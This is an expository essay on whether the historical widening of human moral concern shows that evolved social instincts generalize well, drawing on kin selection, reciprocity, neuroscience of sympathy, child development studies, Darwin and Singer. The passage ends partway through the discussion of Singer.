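# Moral circle expansion as evidence that human social instincts generalize well

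## The argument and the terms it uses

Moral circle expansion is an increase over time in the range of beings whose interests people count for their own sake, or in the weight people give those interests. Writers on the subject usually describe a sequence from family to tribe to nation to all of humanity, and then to at least some animals. People now give money to famine relief on continents they have never visited, some stop eating meat for the animals' sake, and philosophers argue over what people today owe to those who will be born two centuries from now.

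The apparent widening of human concern to strangers, animals and the unborn is odd, given where that concern came from. The inborn dispositions behind it, including parental care and sympathy, evolved while people lived among relatives in small bands. Nobody in such a band could feed a stranger on another continent, so natural selection could not have favored wanting to. Some writers find the widening encouraging. They argue that if care that arose among kin now extends so far, it must hold up in conditions very unlike the ones that produced it. A few of them apply this conclusion to the design of artificial intelligence. Whether the conclusion is right depends mostly on what caused the widening, and partly on whether any widening took place.

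The image of a circle is much older than the evolutionary puzzle. *Hierocles the Stoic* (Ramelli, 2009) collects the surviving work of a Stoic philosopher of the early second century who placed each person's mind at the centre of a set of rings. Close family are nearest the centre, followed by more distant relatives, fellow citizens, people of the same ethnicity and finally the whole human race. Hierocles urged his readers to pull the rings inward, for instance by calling a cousin "brother", and he admitted that this takes effort, because distance in blood "will subtract something of goodwill". The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky used the circle to describe historical change. In an 1869 passage quoted in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* (Graham, Waytz and colleagues, 2017), he wrote that at one time "the benevolent affections embrace merely the family", and that the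 circle later takes in a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, humanity and the animal world. Lecky thought that affection drives this expansion, while the philosopher Peter Singer, who popularized the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), attributed it to reason.

### Terms

The *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. A farmer who looks after a cow only for her milk has not included her in his moral circle. People usually give less weight to more distant members, so someone may sincerely count a stranger's death as a loss and still spend a thousand times more on her own child's health. Impartial concern gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them, and hardly anyone lives by it. Expansion can mean including more beings or giving more weight to those included, and one can happen without the other. For example, a country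 could pass its first law against cruelty to animals in the same decade that its farms begin to confine far more of them.

*Social instincts* are inborn dispositions towards others, including parental care, sympathy, loyalty, the wish for approval and spite. Graham and colleagues review experiments in which infants and small children both favour their own group and help strangers. Infants of five to six months prefer to look at someone who has just spoken in the language or accent of their own group, and three-year-olds give more to siblings and friends than to strangers. Yet one-year-olds will help an unrelated stranger finish a task with no clear benefit to themselves. Graham and colleagues think both tendencies are likely to be at least partly inborn, though they do not rule out that children acquire them through experience even at that age.

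An *innate drive* is a source of reward or displeasure in the brain that the genes specify, such as the pleasure of sweetness or the pain of a burn. A *learned desire* is something a person comes to want because experience has tied it to reward, as happens with money. Concern for others might likewise consist of a few innate drives, such as distress at a child's crying or pleasure in a friend's approval, and a large, open-ended set of desires learned from them. *Drive-based care* is concern that rests on innate drives, directly or through learned desires, rather than on a principle or rule someone has adopted. A nurse who cannot bear to watch a patient suffer shows drive-based care, while a donor who gives away a tenth of his income because an argument convinced him, and feels little as he does it, acts on a principle. Most people's concern for others is a mixture of the two.

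A disposition *generalizes well* when it keeps producing the intended kind of behaviour in situations unlike those in which it formed. Natural selection has no intentions, so for instincts we have to choose a standard for what counts as intended. If the standard is how many copies of a person's genes the instinct helps pass on, then a man who spends his savings on strangers instead of his children shows an instinct generalizing badly. The argument works only if the standard is what the person acting on the instinct is trying to achieve, which is the welfare of whoever they care about. The two standards agree about a mother feeding her baby but disagree about nearly everything in the outer rings of the moral circle.

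### Help for relatives

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) pointed out that mathematical models of natural selection had long left almost no room for a trait that on average harms the creature that has it. Parental care was the accepted exception. Hamilton observed that offspring differ from other relatives only in how closely they are related to the parent and in a certain asymmetry in the relationship. If an individual carries a certain gene, a child and a full sibling each have a one-in-two chance of carrying a copy. Selection can therefore favour a gene through its effects on any of its bearer's relatives, a process that biologists call kin selection. Dawkins (1979) described parental care as a special case of it.

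The condition has become known as Hamilton's rule. Selection favours help when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the receiver, and *r* is their relatedness, the fraction of the helper's genes that the receiver can be expected to carry through common descent. Cost and benefit are both in units of fitness, roughly the number of offspring an individual raises to adulthood. The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* gives the equivalent form *b* > *c*/*r*.

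Hamilton derived the rule by attributing every effect on reproduction to the individual who caused it and splitting the effect on a relative in two. A share *r* goes to copies of the helper's own genes. The remaining 1 − *r*, which he called the "diluting effect", goes to other genes in the proportions already present in the population, so it cannot change which genes are becoming more or less common. The net gain to the helper's genes is therefore *rb* − *c*, and the rule follows. This also answers the common objection that all humans share the great majority of their genes, so selection should make them help each other without distinction. A gene that everyone already carries cannot become more common, whoever receives the help.

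The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's 1955 example of an adult who sees a child drowning, which Hamilton (1964) takes up in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, shows how quickly the case for helping weakens as relatedness falls. Suppose that the rescuer runs a one-in-ten risk of dying, that the child will certainly drown without help, and that the two lives count equally in reproductive terms. The cost is then 0.1 and the benefit is 1, so selection favors the rescue if *r* × *b* exceeds 0.1. The product is 0.5 for a full sibling (*r* = 1/2), 0.125 for a first cousin (1/8) and about 0.03 for a second cousin (1/32), so selection favors rescuing the sibling and, barely, the first cousin, but not the second cousin. For a stranger *r* is about 0, and selection does not favor the rescue at any risk. If the rescuer is sure to die, he must save more than two siblings or more than eight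 first cousins for selection to favor the act. Khan, in *The genetical evolution of social behaviour*, repeats Haldane's quip that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, although at exactly those numbers he would only break even.

The same arithmetic applies to taking resources from relatives. Hamilton worked out that siblings should deprive one another of resources whenever the taker can use at least half of what he takes. This limit almost disappears for distant relatives, and he wrote that, from a gene's point of view, it is worthwhile to deprive a large number of them for a small advantage. Kin selection on its own therefore favors taking from strangers, not just ignoring them.

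Hamilton's rule also allows for help beyond the immediate family. When helping barely reduces the helper's own reproduction, selection can favour it even if relatedness (*r*) is low. Hamilton explained mutual grooming in monkey troops and preening in bird flocks this way. In a human band that included many relatives, selection could have favoured a good deal of general kindness, as long as each act took little from the helper.

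### Help for those who will repay

Reciprocal altruism does not require shared genes. An individual gives something up to help another who has helped it before or is likely to help it later, and it gains on average if the value of the return times the chance of getting it exceeds what it gave up. If it gives up 1 and may get back 3, the favour is worth doing when the chance of a return is better than one in three. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe a 2008 experiment in which Krams and colleagues gave 32 pairs of flycatchers, small songbirds, the chance to help neighbours against an owl. Thirty pairs attacked the owl near neighbours who had earlier helped them, two stayed at the nest, and none helped neighbours who had earlier failed to help. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) explained much of human social feeling, including friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust and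 aspects of guilt, as adaptations for regulating such exchanges. He also included suspicion, moralistic aggression and some forms of hypocrisy, and thought that every human being has tendencies to cheat as well as to help.

### The stranger who will never return the favour

When someone sends money anonymously to a family abroad, kin selection offers no return because relatedness is about zero, and reciprocity offers none because the chance of repayment is zero. Any gift is therefore a loss to the giver. A better reputation might make up for the loss if the neighbours heard of the gift, but anonymity rules this out. The same reasoning applies to helping a hen on a farm the donor will never see. People not yet born cannot repay anyone now alive. Even among a person's own descendants, relatedness halves with each generation, so a descendant eight generations on has an *r* of 1/256.

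Selection between groups is another possible explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, altruists do worse than selfish members of their own group, but groups with many altruists may outlast groups with few. This could explain sacrifice for a whole band, including non-kin, but hardly sacrifice for outsiders, because it depends on some groups surviving while others die out.

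The argument so far concerns which genes spread under given conditions, and it doesn't settle how an animal behaves once those conditions change. An animal can't see its neighbours' genes, so it has to rely on signs of kinship. Hamilton suggested that it might get much of the benefit by being more generous near home than far from it, or by sparing rivals that look familiar. As an example of how such signs can mislead, he cites Niko Tinbergen's observation that herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, which is about when chicks become mobile enough to wander into the wrong nest. A gull will therefore care for an unrelated chick that turns up on the second day. Human sympathy may also respond to signs of kinship, which a photograph of a starving child supplies even when the child is unrelated to the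 viewer. This is only one possible explanation of concern for strangers. Hamilton also expected animals that know one another individually to be hostile to outsiders, and he cites reports of social animals that attack newcomers or push them down to the lowest rank.

### The argument in five statements

With these pieces in place, the argument from the moral circle runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped the human social instincts for life among kin and in small bands.
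2. Human concern now reaches much further, to strangers, animals and future people.
3. The instincts themselves did the extending.
4. The extension is good and stable.
5. Therefore drive-based care generalizes well.

The argument depends on Statement 1 more than it seems to. If selection had already prepared people to care about distant strangers, such care would be the normal operation of an instinct rather than evidence that social instincts generalize.

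Writers who hold that the instincts extend on their own accept all five statements. Those who credit reasoning, as Singer does and Charles Darwin did before him, deny that the instincts did the extending (statement 3), though they can agree that the instincts supplied something to extend. Those who credit culture and institutions also deny statement 3, and they have grounds to doubt that the extension is stable (statement 4), since concern that depends on laws, trade and schooling may shrink when those weaken. Others deny that concern reaches much further than it did (statement 2). They think some beings have moved into the circle while others, such as ancestors and gods, have moved out, so there may be no net extension to explain.

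Disagreement over statement 3 is often about how much drives, reasoning and institutions each contributed. Sympathy may supply the motive while an argument or a law directs it toward new objects. If so, the human record is evidence about drives combined with reasoning and institutions, and much weaker evidence about drives alone, the subject of statement 5.

There is also a gap between statements 4 and 5, because sympathy is not the only instinct that has stretched. Loyalty to a band of a few dozen people, and the readiness to kill for it, now extend to nations of hundreds of millions. If stretching shows that the kind instincts are robust, it shows that the hostile ones are too, so anyone arguing for statement 5 has to explain why sympathy should prevail.

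## The case that the instincts themselves extend

Like the herring gull that accepts a strange chick, people have to recognize kin by signs, such as an infant's face and proportions, a cry of distress, or years spent growing up in the same household. After fifteen years together, an adopted brother shows the same sign as a biological one, and a puppy has many of a baby's features. On this view, concern for strangers needs no special explanation, because the signs that trigger the instincts don't reliably distinguish kin from strangers.

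In *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, Krasnow and Delton (2016) distinguish the "deep logic" of an evolved preference, or why selection favoured it, from its "surface logic", or how it responds to the information available. Sexual attraction evolved to find fertile partners, but it can only respond to cues such as age, health and looks, so men are still attracted to women who use contraception. A taste for calorie-dense food was useful when such food was scarce but now leads people to overeat. Warmth towards a stranger's baby would be another case, since the deep logic concerns one's own offspring but the surface logic responds to anything small and round-faced that cries.

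Steven Byrnes, who came to neuroscience through an interest in the safety of artificial general intelligence, proposes how such a mechanism might work in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He suggests that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain crude, genetically fixed detectors for simple patterns in what an animal sees, hears or smells. A detector for venomous spiders reacts to something like a skittering blob, so it also responds to centipedes and harmless spiders, and misses a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have similar detectors for members of their own species, which in humans would respond to faces, voices and ways of walking.

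If instincts of this sort extend moral concern to strangers, then strangers who show the signs that trigger those instincts should get much more help than strangers in equal need who do not. This concern should also appear early in childhood, before anyone could have argued a child into it.

### An urge that began with offspring

Stephanie Preston, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, bases an account of this kind on parental care. Her 2022 book on the subject is *The Altruistic Urge* (Quanta Magazine, *The Joy of Why* podcast, 2024). She starts from how rats, mice and monkeys care for their helpless young and retrieve them when they stray. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes how circuits that deal with reward and motivation, working with dopamine, oxytocin and the hormones of pregnancy and birth, turn an animal's avoidance of newborns into approach.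 Giving birth can cause this change, but so can habituation, in females that have never mated and even in males. Once the circuits are active, the animal may also retrieve and protect distressed young that are not its own.

Preston proposes that the same system leads people to enter burning buildings and icy water to rescue strangers. Some evidence suggests that human adults respond to infants in general through related chemistry. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* reviews experiments in which a nasal dose of oxytocin increased adults' preference for infant faces and made women more responsive to infant crying.

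In *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* (2023), Vickers, Seidler and colleagues, with Preston as senior researcher, tested the idea by measuring donations to charity. Participants read descriptions of charities, some helping babies or children and others helping adults. Each description had four versions, in which the help was either immediate or preparatory and either heroic or nurturing. Capsized boaters, for example, were helped by people jumping in to stop them drowning (immediate, heroic), warming those already pulled out (immediate, nurturing), making rescue harnesses (preparatory, heroic) or buying blankets (preparatory, nurturing). On each trial participants earned five to nine tokens and chose how many to donate, and they later received cash for those they kept. The researchers scanned the brains of 29 people during the task. They also ran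 it with another 117 students outside the scanner, because the scanned group might have been too small to show how the three factors combined.

Participants gave most to charities that offered babies and children immediate, nurturing help. This pattern of giving correlated with more activity and more grey matter in brain regions that prepare movement, but the brain findings come from few people and don't show causation. The donations are easier to interpret because they cost the givers a little money and went to strangers.

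The experiment supports the first prediction, but it also shows that the instinct is selective. Immediacy helped to attract money, even though a blanket bought in advance may save the same boater as one wrapped round him on the quay. According to a review of Preston's book in Inside Story, ideal victims are in grave danger, helpless and cute, and ideal rescuers are confident and skilled rather than unusually compassionate. Someone who will die of malaria next year shows few of these signs of need today, a hen in a shed shows hardly more, and a person born in the year 2200 shows none. If care for offspring were the only mechanism, concern should weaken for distant strangers, animals and future people, the groups whose inclusion makes moral circle expansion surprising. The review reports, however, that Preston offers her model as one of several mechanisms, alongside reciprocity, social norms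 and reflective morality.

### Whether generosity to strangers is a mistake

One common reading of human generosity is that kindness to strangers is a misapplied instinct. People evolved in bands where almost everyone they met was a relative or a regular partner, so a rule of being kind to whoever was in front of them worked well enough. In a city, the same rule leads them to help people who will never return the favor, much as the taste for sugar now damages teeth. The evidence usually comes from economic games such as the dictator game, in which one person divides real money between herself and an anonymous stranger she will never meet. Many people give some of it away.

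Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue instead that generosity in one-time encounters is a necessary by-product of selection for ordinary reciprocity, because nobody can be sure that two people won't meet again. A person loses a little by helping someone she never sees again, but she may lose a lifelong partnership by refusing someone she would have met every week.

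Some made-up numbers show how lopsided this is. Suppose that helping costs 1 and that a lasting partnership is worth 20. If *p* is the chance of meeting again, helping is the better bet whenever

20*p* > 1 − *p*

which holds for any *p* above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that she will never see the other person again should still help. Delton and Krasnow (2014) make the point with a stranger in an airport, whom you will probably never see again, and ask "why risk it?"

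To check that selection would behave this way, Delton and colleagues simulated populations of agents who met in pairs, sometimes once and sometimes repeatedly, and had only imperfect signs of whether they would meet again. They varied the costs and benefits of cooperation, the length of relationships and the odds of meeting again. In the great majority of settings, evolution favoured agents that cooperated even with partners they would not meet again. The few exceptions were mostly settings in which cooperation did not evolve between regular partners either. The simulations excluded reputation and selection between groups, so neither can explain the result.

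The size of the effect depends on how much someone loses by mistakenly refusing to cooperate. If a partner readily forgives a bad start, the refuser loses less, so selection favours generosity less strongly. Some theorists also doubt that individual selection is enough. Zefferman concluded from simulations published in 2014 that cultural selection is needed, but Delton and Krasnow replied that brief relationships do not require such a complicated explanation.

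If the model is right, generosity to strangers is not a mistake, but it also provides less evidence that social instincts generalize, since tipping a waiter on holiday would be the instinct working as it always has. The model covers only people whom the giver meets and might meet again, and it favours small sacrifices, so it does not explain concern for farm animals and future people.

The same logic applies to less attractive instincts, such as the urge to punish. People pay to punish strangers in anonymous games played only once, and Krasnow and Delton explain this as a bargaining instinct suited to a world in which people would meet the offender again. In their simulations, some willingness to punish evolved easily in groups of up to 25.

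### Sympathy as a source of reward

Signs such as a baby's face explain why people help a stranger in front of them, but not how they come to care about a stranger they have only read about. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to show how an inborn drive could extend to someone who is not there.

He treats the brain as a system that learns by reinforcement and comes to favour whatever tends to precede a reward signal. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal in its brain, not the cheese. The concepts active just before a signal arrives become learned desires, whether for a nap or for world peace. But learning never stops, so a desire that no longer predicts reward soon fades.

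Byrnes proposes that a single "compassion / spite circuit" produces much of human social feeling. Its output depends on whether the brain classifies the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you. The combinations of these two conditions give four kinds of reward.

| | Friend, or someone you admire | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about you | Sympathy Reward: pleasure when they are happy, displeasure when they suffer | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure when they suffer, displeasure when they are happy |
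| Thinking about you | Approval Reward: pleasure when they like or admire you | Provocation Reward: pleasure in picking fights with them |

Sympathy Reward is the part that matters most for the moral circle, and Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain its reach. Suppose a man sees a large spider on the wall. His inborn detector reacts, and he feels a jolt of displeasure, which Byrnes calls a negative reward. When he closes his eyes, the spider is as dangerous as before, but the detector has nothing to react to. Genes can build a circuit that responds to the sight of a spider, but not one that responds directly to the fact that a spider is nearby, because he knows that fact only through concepts he has learned.

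There are two ways a man might go on minding a spider he can no longer see. In the first, his learned dislike of visible spiders spills over to unseen ones because the two thoughts are similar. Byrnes calls this generalization downstream of the reward signal. He argues that it cannot last, because the man's spider detector triggers no displeasure when he thinks about an unseen spider. His brain would gradually learn the difference and stop treating unseen spiders as bad, and he would learn to shut his eyes to feel better.

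In the second, the generalizing happens before the reward signal. A separate part of the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the detector's firing, and it can then set off the same reaction without the detector. When the man merely believes that a spider is behind him, this predictor fires and he feels real displeasure. That displeasure keeps confirming his dislike of unseen spiders, so the dislike persists.

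But the predictor could also learn that thinking of an unseen spider does not mean one is visible. Byrnes answers in his 2024 essay that the predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing. When someone imagines or remembers a spider, the brain uses the predictor but does not correct it. The argument depends heavily on the idea that the brain switches learning on and off, which Byrnes describes as newer than his claims about detectors and predictors, though he feels "pretty good" about it.

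The same arrangement would apply to people. Detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal that amounts to "thinking of a person", and the predictor lets the signal come on when the person is absent. A woman can then feel distress about a friend in a hospital three hundred miles away. The mechanism isn't limited to people she has met, so a vivid newspaper report could make her feel distress about a stranger. Byrnes extends this account to moral principles. He thinks that when people consider whether to prevent the suffering of all sentient beings, they find some thoughts appealing and others repellent, and that Sympathy Reward is a large part of the reason. Darwin also started from social instincts but gave reasoning a larger role.

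If Byrnes is right, human concern for distant people is continually rewarded, unlike a habit that has not yet worn off. This is the best reason anyone has offered for expecting drive-based care to last under new conditions. But the account is a hypothesis, and Byrnes calls its specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He does not know where in the brain the signal for thinking of a person sits. His guess is the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, the region rodents rely on to retrieve their pups. That location would fit Preston's account, but it has not been confirmed.

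### Where sympathy misses its target

A mechanism that relies on signs will sometimes ignore a being that deserves concern and sometimes respond to one that does not. Byrnes calls these errors false negatives and false positives. His example of a false negative is indifference to the suffering of slaves. His examples of false positives are concern for teddy bears and Blake Lemoine's attempt to help LaMDA, an AI language model. He leaves open whether campaigning for insects is also a false positive.

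He lists several ways sympathy can fail to start or be weakened. People may not be thinking about the sufferer, or may be thinking about him without seeing him as a person, for instance by attending to a deformity instead of a face or by regarding him as a kind of automaton. They may have classed him as an enemy, in which case his pain pleases them. They may see him as unimportant, which weakens sympathy without eliminating it, or believe he is doing better than he is.

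People also have a motive to make these errors. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to someone who feels sympathy, and helping is only one way to end that feeling. It is usually easier to look away, or to decide that the sufferer brought it on himself, does not feel things as others do, or is actually content. Byrnes thinks that people do all of these things, and that the puzzle is why they ever attend to a suffering friend. He suggests that they enjoy picturing themselves as compassionate because others would admire it, that anxiety brings their attention back to the problem, and that love and other drives play a part. A similar question arises about helping in other animals. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note that critics have asked whether rodents that free trapped companions mean to help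 them or only want to relieve their own alarm.

Even when sympathy is aroused, it can do harm. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* suggests that signs of need may trigger an automatic urge to help in anyone who feels concern for the sufferer. It draws on experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, who induced people to feel empathy for a particular person. Participants unfairly favoured that person even when someone else was in greater need, kept cooperating in a game after the person had betrayed them, and gave the person money at the expense of their whole group. Byrnes makes the related point that a wish to make someone feel better now can leave that person worse off later.

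Sympathy best serves the welfare of those a person cares about when the sufferer is visible, likeable and easy to help, and when helping requires little sacrifice. In Byrnes's own account, the setting for friend or enemy is as innate as sympathy. A campaign that persuades people to regard their neighbours as vermin works on the same circuit as one that raises money for refugees, and nothing in the circuit favours the second.

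### Whether care learned from reward persists

Byrnes proposes a dedicated circuit because he thinks ordinary learning would not be enough. Others are more hopeful, because a brain that values its own comfort has to use many of the same concepts to think about somebody else's comfort, so some of the value might carry over without such a circuit. People sometimes call this "empathy by default". If it were true, concern for others would follow almost automatically from intelligence, and its spread to strangers would be less surprising.

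Byrnes accepts that some value may carry over at first, but objects that this is generalization downstream of reward, like the dislike of unseen spiders. A woman can tell her own headache from her colleague's, and when the colleague's headache does not hurt her, she will learn that it does not matter to her. Learned preferences routinely track such differences. A child who gets ice cream only after dinner does not grow up feeling that ice cream at noon is wrong.

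People may never see enough counterexamples to unlearn the lesson that other people's happiness is good news, because kindness is rewarded nearly everywhere. Children depend on contented parents, adults depend on colleagues and customers, and people who treat others well are usually treated well in return. This may well explain a lot of everyday decency, but it is a weaker explanation of the outer moral circle, where kindness brings no such reward. Learning that happy neighbours make life pleasant would not lead a man to skip a meal for a stranger overseas.

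Psychologists at the University of Southern California have since shown that people can acquire concern through reward. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2025, reports four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. According to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, the university's own account, participants watched a cartoon character go through ordinary ups and downs, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen went up or down to show what the participants themselves had gained or lost. For some participants the character's happiness predicted gains, and for others the pairing was reversed.

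The first group later reported more empathy for the character in new scenes, with no money at stake. They also worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's happy moments. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which it would like. Sometimes they lost points by choosing the card it liked. Those who had learned to link its happiness with their own gain were more likely to choose that card despite the loss, or to hesitate longer before choosing another.

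Wachtel reports that the bond remains strong after the rewards stop, but doesn't say for how long. *Empathy can be taught through simple reward training* (2025), an article on the news site Earth.com, adds that the researchers still want to know how long the effect lasts outside a sequence of rounds on a computer. This matters because Byrnes also expects learned value to carry over for a while. The two sides disagree about what happens after weeks in which the character's happiness brings no gain, or brings losses. An experiment that followed people for that long could distinguish the two views.

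The experiment has two further limits as evidence about the moral circle. The participants were adults who already had whatever social drives humans are born with, so the result cannot show that reward alone would create concern in a mind without them. Their concern for one character also generalized only to new situations, whereas expanding the moral circle requires concern to pass from one individual to others, which is a harder test. The reversed pairing matters too, because if people can learn from a few scenes that another's happiness is good for them, they can presumably learn that it is bad for them. Wachtel notes that bonds of concern may be harder to form in competitive settings, where one person's gain is another's loss.

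### Children who include almost everyone

If moral concern rests on instinct, it should appear early in childhood. In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) review studies of children mostly aged 5 to 10 and conclude that, in several respects, younger children have a wider moral circle than older children and adults do. Many psychologists had expected the opposite, because they thought children start out preferring their kin and extend their concern to others through reasoning.

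The broadest evidence comes from children in Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda. Researchers told them stories in which a child had fallen over or was hungry and a parent, friend or stranger was present, then asked whether that person had to help. The youngest children in all five countries generally said yes, whoever the person was. In Germany and the United States, older children thought that only parents had to help. Older children in India and Japan generally still said that friends and strangers had to, and older children in Uganda were even more likely to say so than younger ones.

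Two other comparisons of children with adults rest on narrower evidence. In two American studies, children aged five to nine and adults judged whether a bystander had to help someone nearby or far away. The younger children were more likely to say that he did, regardless of distance, and they explained this by pointing to the need ("She might have broken her leg"). Older children tended to say that people may choose what they want to do. In another American study, which other researchers have since repeated in Poland and Spain, children of the same ages chose between saving people and animals. They tended to save two dogs, or ten pigs, over one person. Adults saved the one person even against a hundred dogs or pigs.

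These results count against the view that inborn feeling is narrow and only argument widens it, since few six-year-olds have met such arguments. Marshall and colleagues conclude that people could draw on an early tendency to care for distant others instead of treating their instincts as a bias to overcome. Their case would be stronger if the children had been asked to make a sacrifice. They gave up nothing by saying that a bystander in a story must help, or by saving an imaginary dog.

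Marshall and colleagues studied judgements rather than behaviour because circumstances often stop people from acting on what they believe. They regard the findings on children's behaviour as too mixed for a firm conclusion. Some studies find that children become more selective with age in whom they help or share with, and others find the opposite. As they grow older, children become more willing to donate stickers to strangers and to give up their own resources to correct an inequality between others. The best behavioural evidence for early generosity is that toddlers readily help strangers, though the favours are small, such as handing back a dropped object. Warneken and Tomasello (2009), in *The roots of human altruism*, note that chimpanzees also help without concrete rewards, and they conclude that infants are naturally altruistic and that social experience later shapes this tendency.

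By age five, children have also heard parents and teachers tell them to be kind to everyone. Marshall and colleagues suggest that adults may keep this message simple because young children find it hard to weigh several things at once. The children's inclusive answers might therefore repeat what they were taught. They might also give those answers because they do not yet understand that helping one person can mean failing another. The reviewers say that only further research with infants could support strong claims about where the moral circle begins.

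Even if young children's wide moral circle is wholly inborn, it does not stay wide by itself. Among German and American children it narrows considerably within a few years, at least in what they say, while among Ugandan children it widens. These children presumably start with much the same social instincts, so the instincts cannot explain why their judgements later diverge.

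## The case that reasoning extends the instincts

Reasoning is one possible explanation for why children's judgements change as they grow up, and some writers think it also widened the moral circle as a whole. In their view, evolution gave people sympathy for a few others, and thinking about that sympathy led them to extend it to people, and eventually animals, that instinct alone would have left out.

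### Darwin on conscience

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, thought that any animal with well-marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. In the second edition, published in 1874, he describes four stages. In the first, the social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of members of its own group, feel some sympathy for them and help them. In the second, the animal becomes able to remember its past actions. Hunger fades after eating and is hard to recall vividly, but the social instincts persist. An animal that remembers stealing a companion's food will therefore feel a lasting dissatisfaction, because the pleasure of eating it now seems slight. In the third stage, language lets the community express its wishes, and common opinion about how members should act becomes their chief guide. In the fourth, habit strengthens both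 sympathy and obedience to the community's judgement.

None of these stages widens the moral circle. Darwin thought an animal's conscience would suit its way of life, so if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. He also believed that early humans judged actions only by their effect on the tribe and did not disapprove of robbing or killing outsiders. This claim relies heavily on travellers' reports, which he interpreted using a Victorian ranking of "savage" and "civilised" peoples, so it is weak evidence of how tribal societies treated strangers.

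Later in the chapter, Darwin wrote that as small tribes unite into larger communities, "the simplest reason" would tell each person to extend his sympathies to everyone in the nation, including those he has never met. After that, "only an artificial barrier" prevents those sympathies from extending to all nations and races. Luco's *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021) treats this reasoning as the fourth stage of Darwin's account. Darwin's own fourth stage is habit, and he introduces this reasoning only when he discusses what happens as societies grow.

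A few lines later, Darwin gives a different explanation for kindness to animals, which seems to "arise incidentally" as our sympathies become "more tender and more widely diffused", until they reach all sentient beings. Once a few people practise it, it spreads to the young through instruction and example and eventually becomes part of public opinion. Someone who thinks the instincts extend themselves can therefore quote Darwin on tender sympathies, while someone who credits reasoning can quote his line about "the simplest reason". *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* traces the moral sentiments in Darwin's account to the parental and social instincts, with reason later helping to shape them. This reading fits the text better than either quotation alone.

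Darwin had a reason to doubt that sympathy would spread by itself. Adam Smith and Alexander Bain had argued that the sight of a hungry person moves us because it revives the memory of our own hunger. Darwin objected that we would then sympathize with everyone alike, whereas we feel far more for those we love. But he never explained why reasoning should lead people to extend their sympathy. A man who learns that he now shares a king with a hundred thousand strangers doesn't have to conclude that he owes them anything. Perhaps Darwin meant that someone who already cares about countrymen he has never met can't exclude foreigners for being strangers, and will struggle to find another difference that justifies excluding them.

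### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981) tries to supply the missing argument. He begins with a group of early humans who already help their kin and return favours. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without justifying the difference, but people who can talk can ask one another why. Suppose a woman says she may take the nuts another member of the tribe has gathered, but nobody may take hers. "Because it benefits me" won't satisfy anyone else, since each of them could say the same. She needs a reason the whole group can accept, so it must be disinterested at least in form. A warrior might say that his prowess entitles him to a larger share. He may believe this only because he is a warrior, but he is now committed to giving as much to anyone who fights as well, and to taking less when his own strength fails.

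Singer admits that the dispute is artificial and that early people probably followed custom much more than they argued like this. But customs are already general rules, impartial in form even when they oppress whole groups. People begin to question them once they see that other societies do things differently. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what they would take to burn them, and they were just as horrified. A Greek who heard this story might start to wonder, as Socrates did, whether his own customs were right.

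Singer argues that the need for disinterested reasons leads to the principle that an ethical decision must give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. "Everyone should look after himself" and "never tell a lie" are disinterested rules too, so he considers how someone might argue that a group should adopt one of them instead. If the rule's defender says it makes everybody better off, he is already relying on equal consideration. If he says he simply prefers it, the group can count his preference along with everyone else's. If he says the rule is true whatever its consequences, he has to explain how moral facts can exist apart from anyone's desires, and Singer thinks nobody has done so.

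All this could happen inside one tribe, as Singer acknowledges. He quotes a biblical law that let the Hebrews keep foreigners as slaves but not one another, which any Israelite could accept though no Canaanite would. Since a group often does better by ignoring outsiders, he has to explain why its members would reason any further. He compares reasoning to an escalator, which is hard to get off before the top even for someone who meant to go only a few metres. A person who has agreed that "it benefits me" and "it benefits my village" are not good enough reasons will find it awkward to insist that "it benefits my society" is one. By the same argument, he will have trouble stopping at his own species. Singer would extend concern only to beings that can feel, because when he tries to imagine being a tree he finds nothing to take into account.

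Consistency alone doesn't take people from concern for their own society to equal concern for everyone. Singer allows that people have special duties to their kin, so long as they accept that other people's duties to their kin are just as important. A nation could likewise favour its own citizens and accept that every other nation may do the same. That position is consistent and treats no society as special, yet it doesn't require anyone to care about foreigners. To rule it out, Singer has to go back to the principle of equal consideration, under which favouring one's own is acceptable only if the practice is good for everyone.

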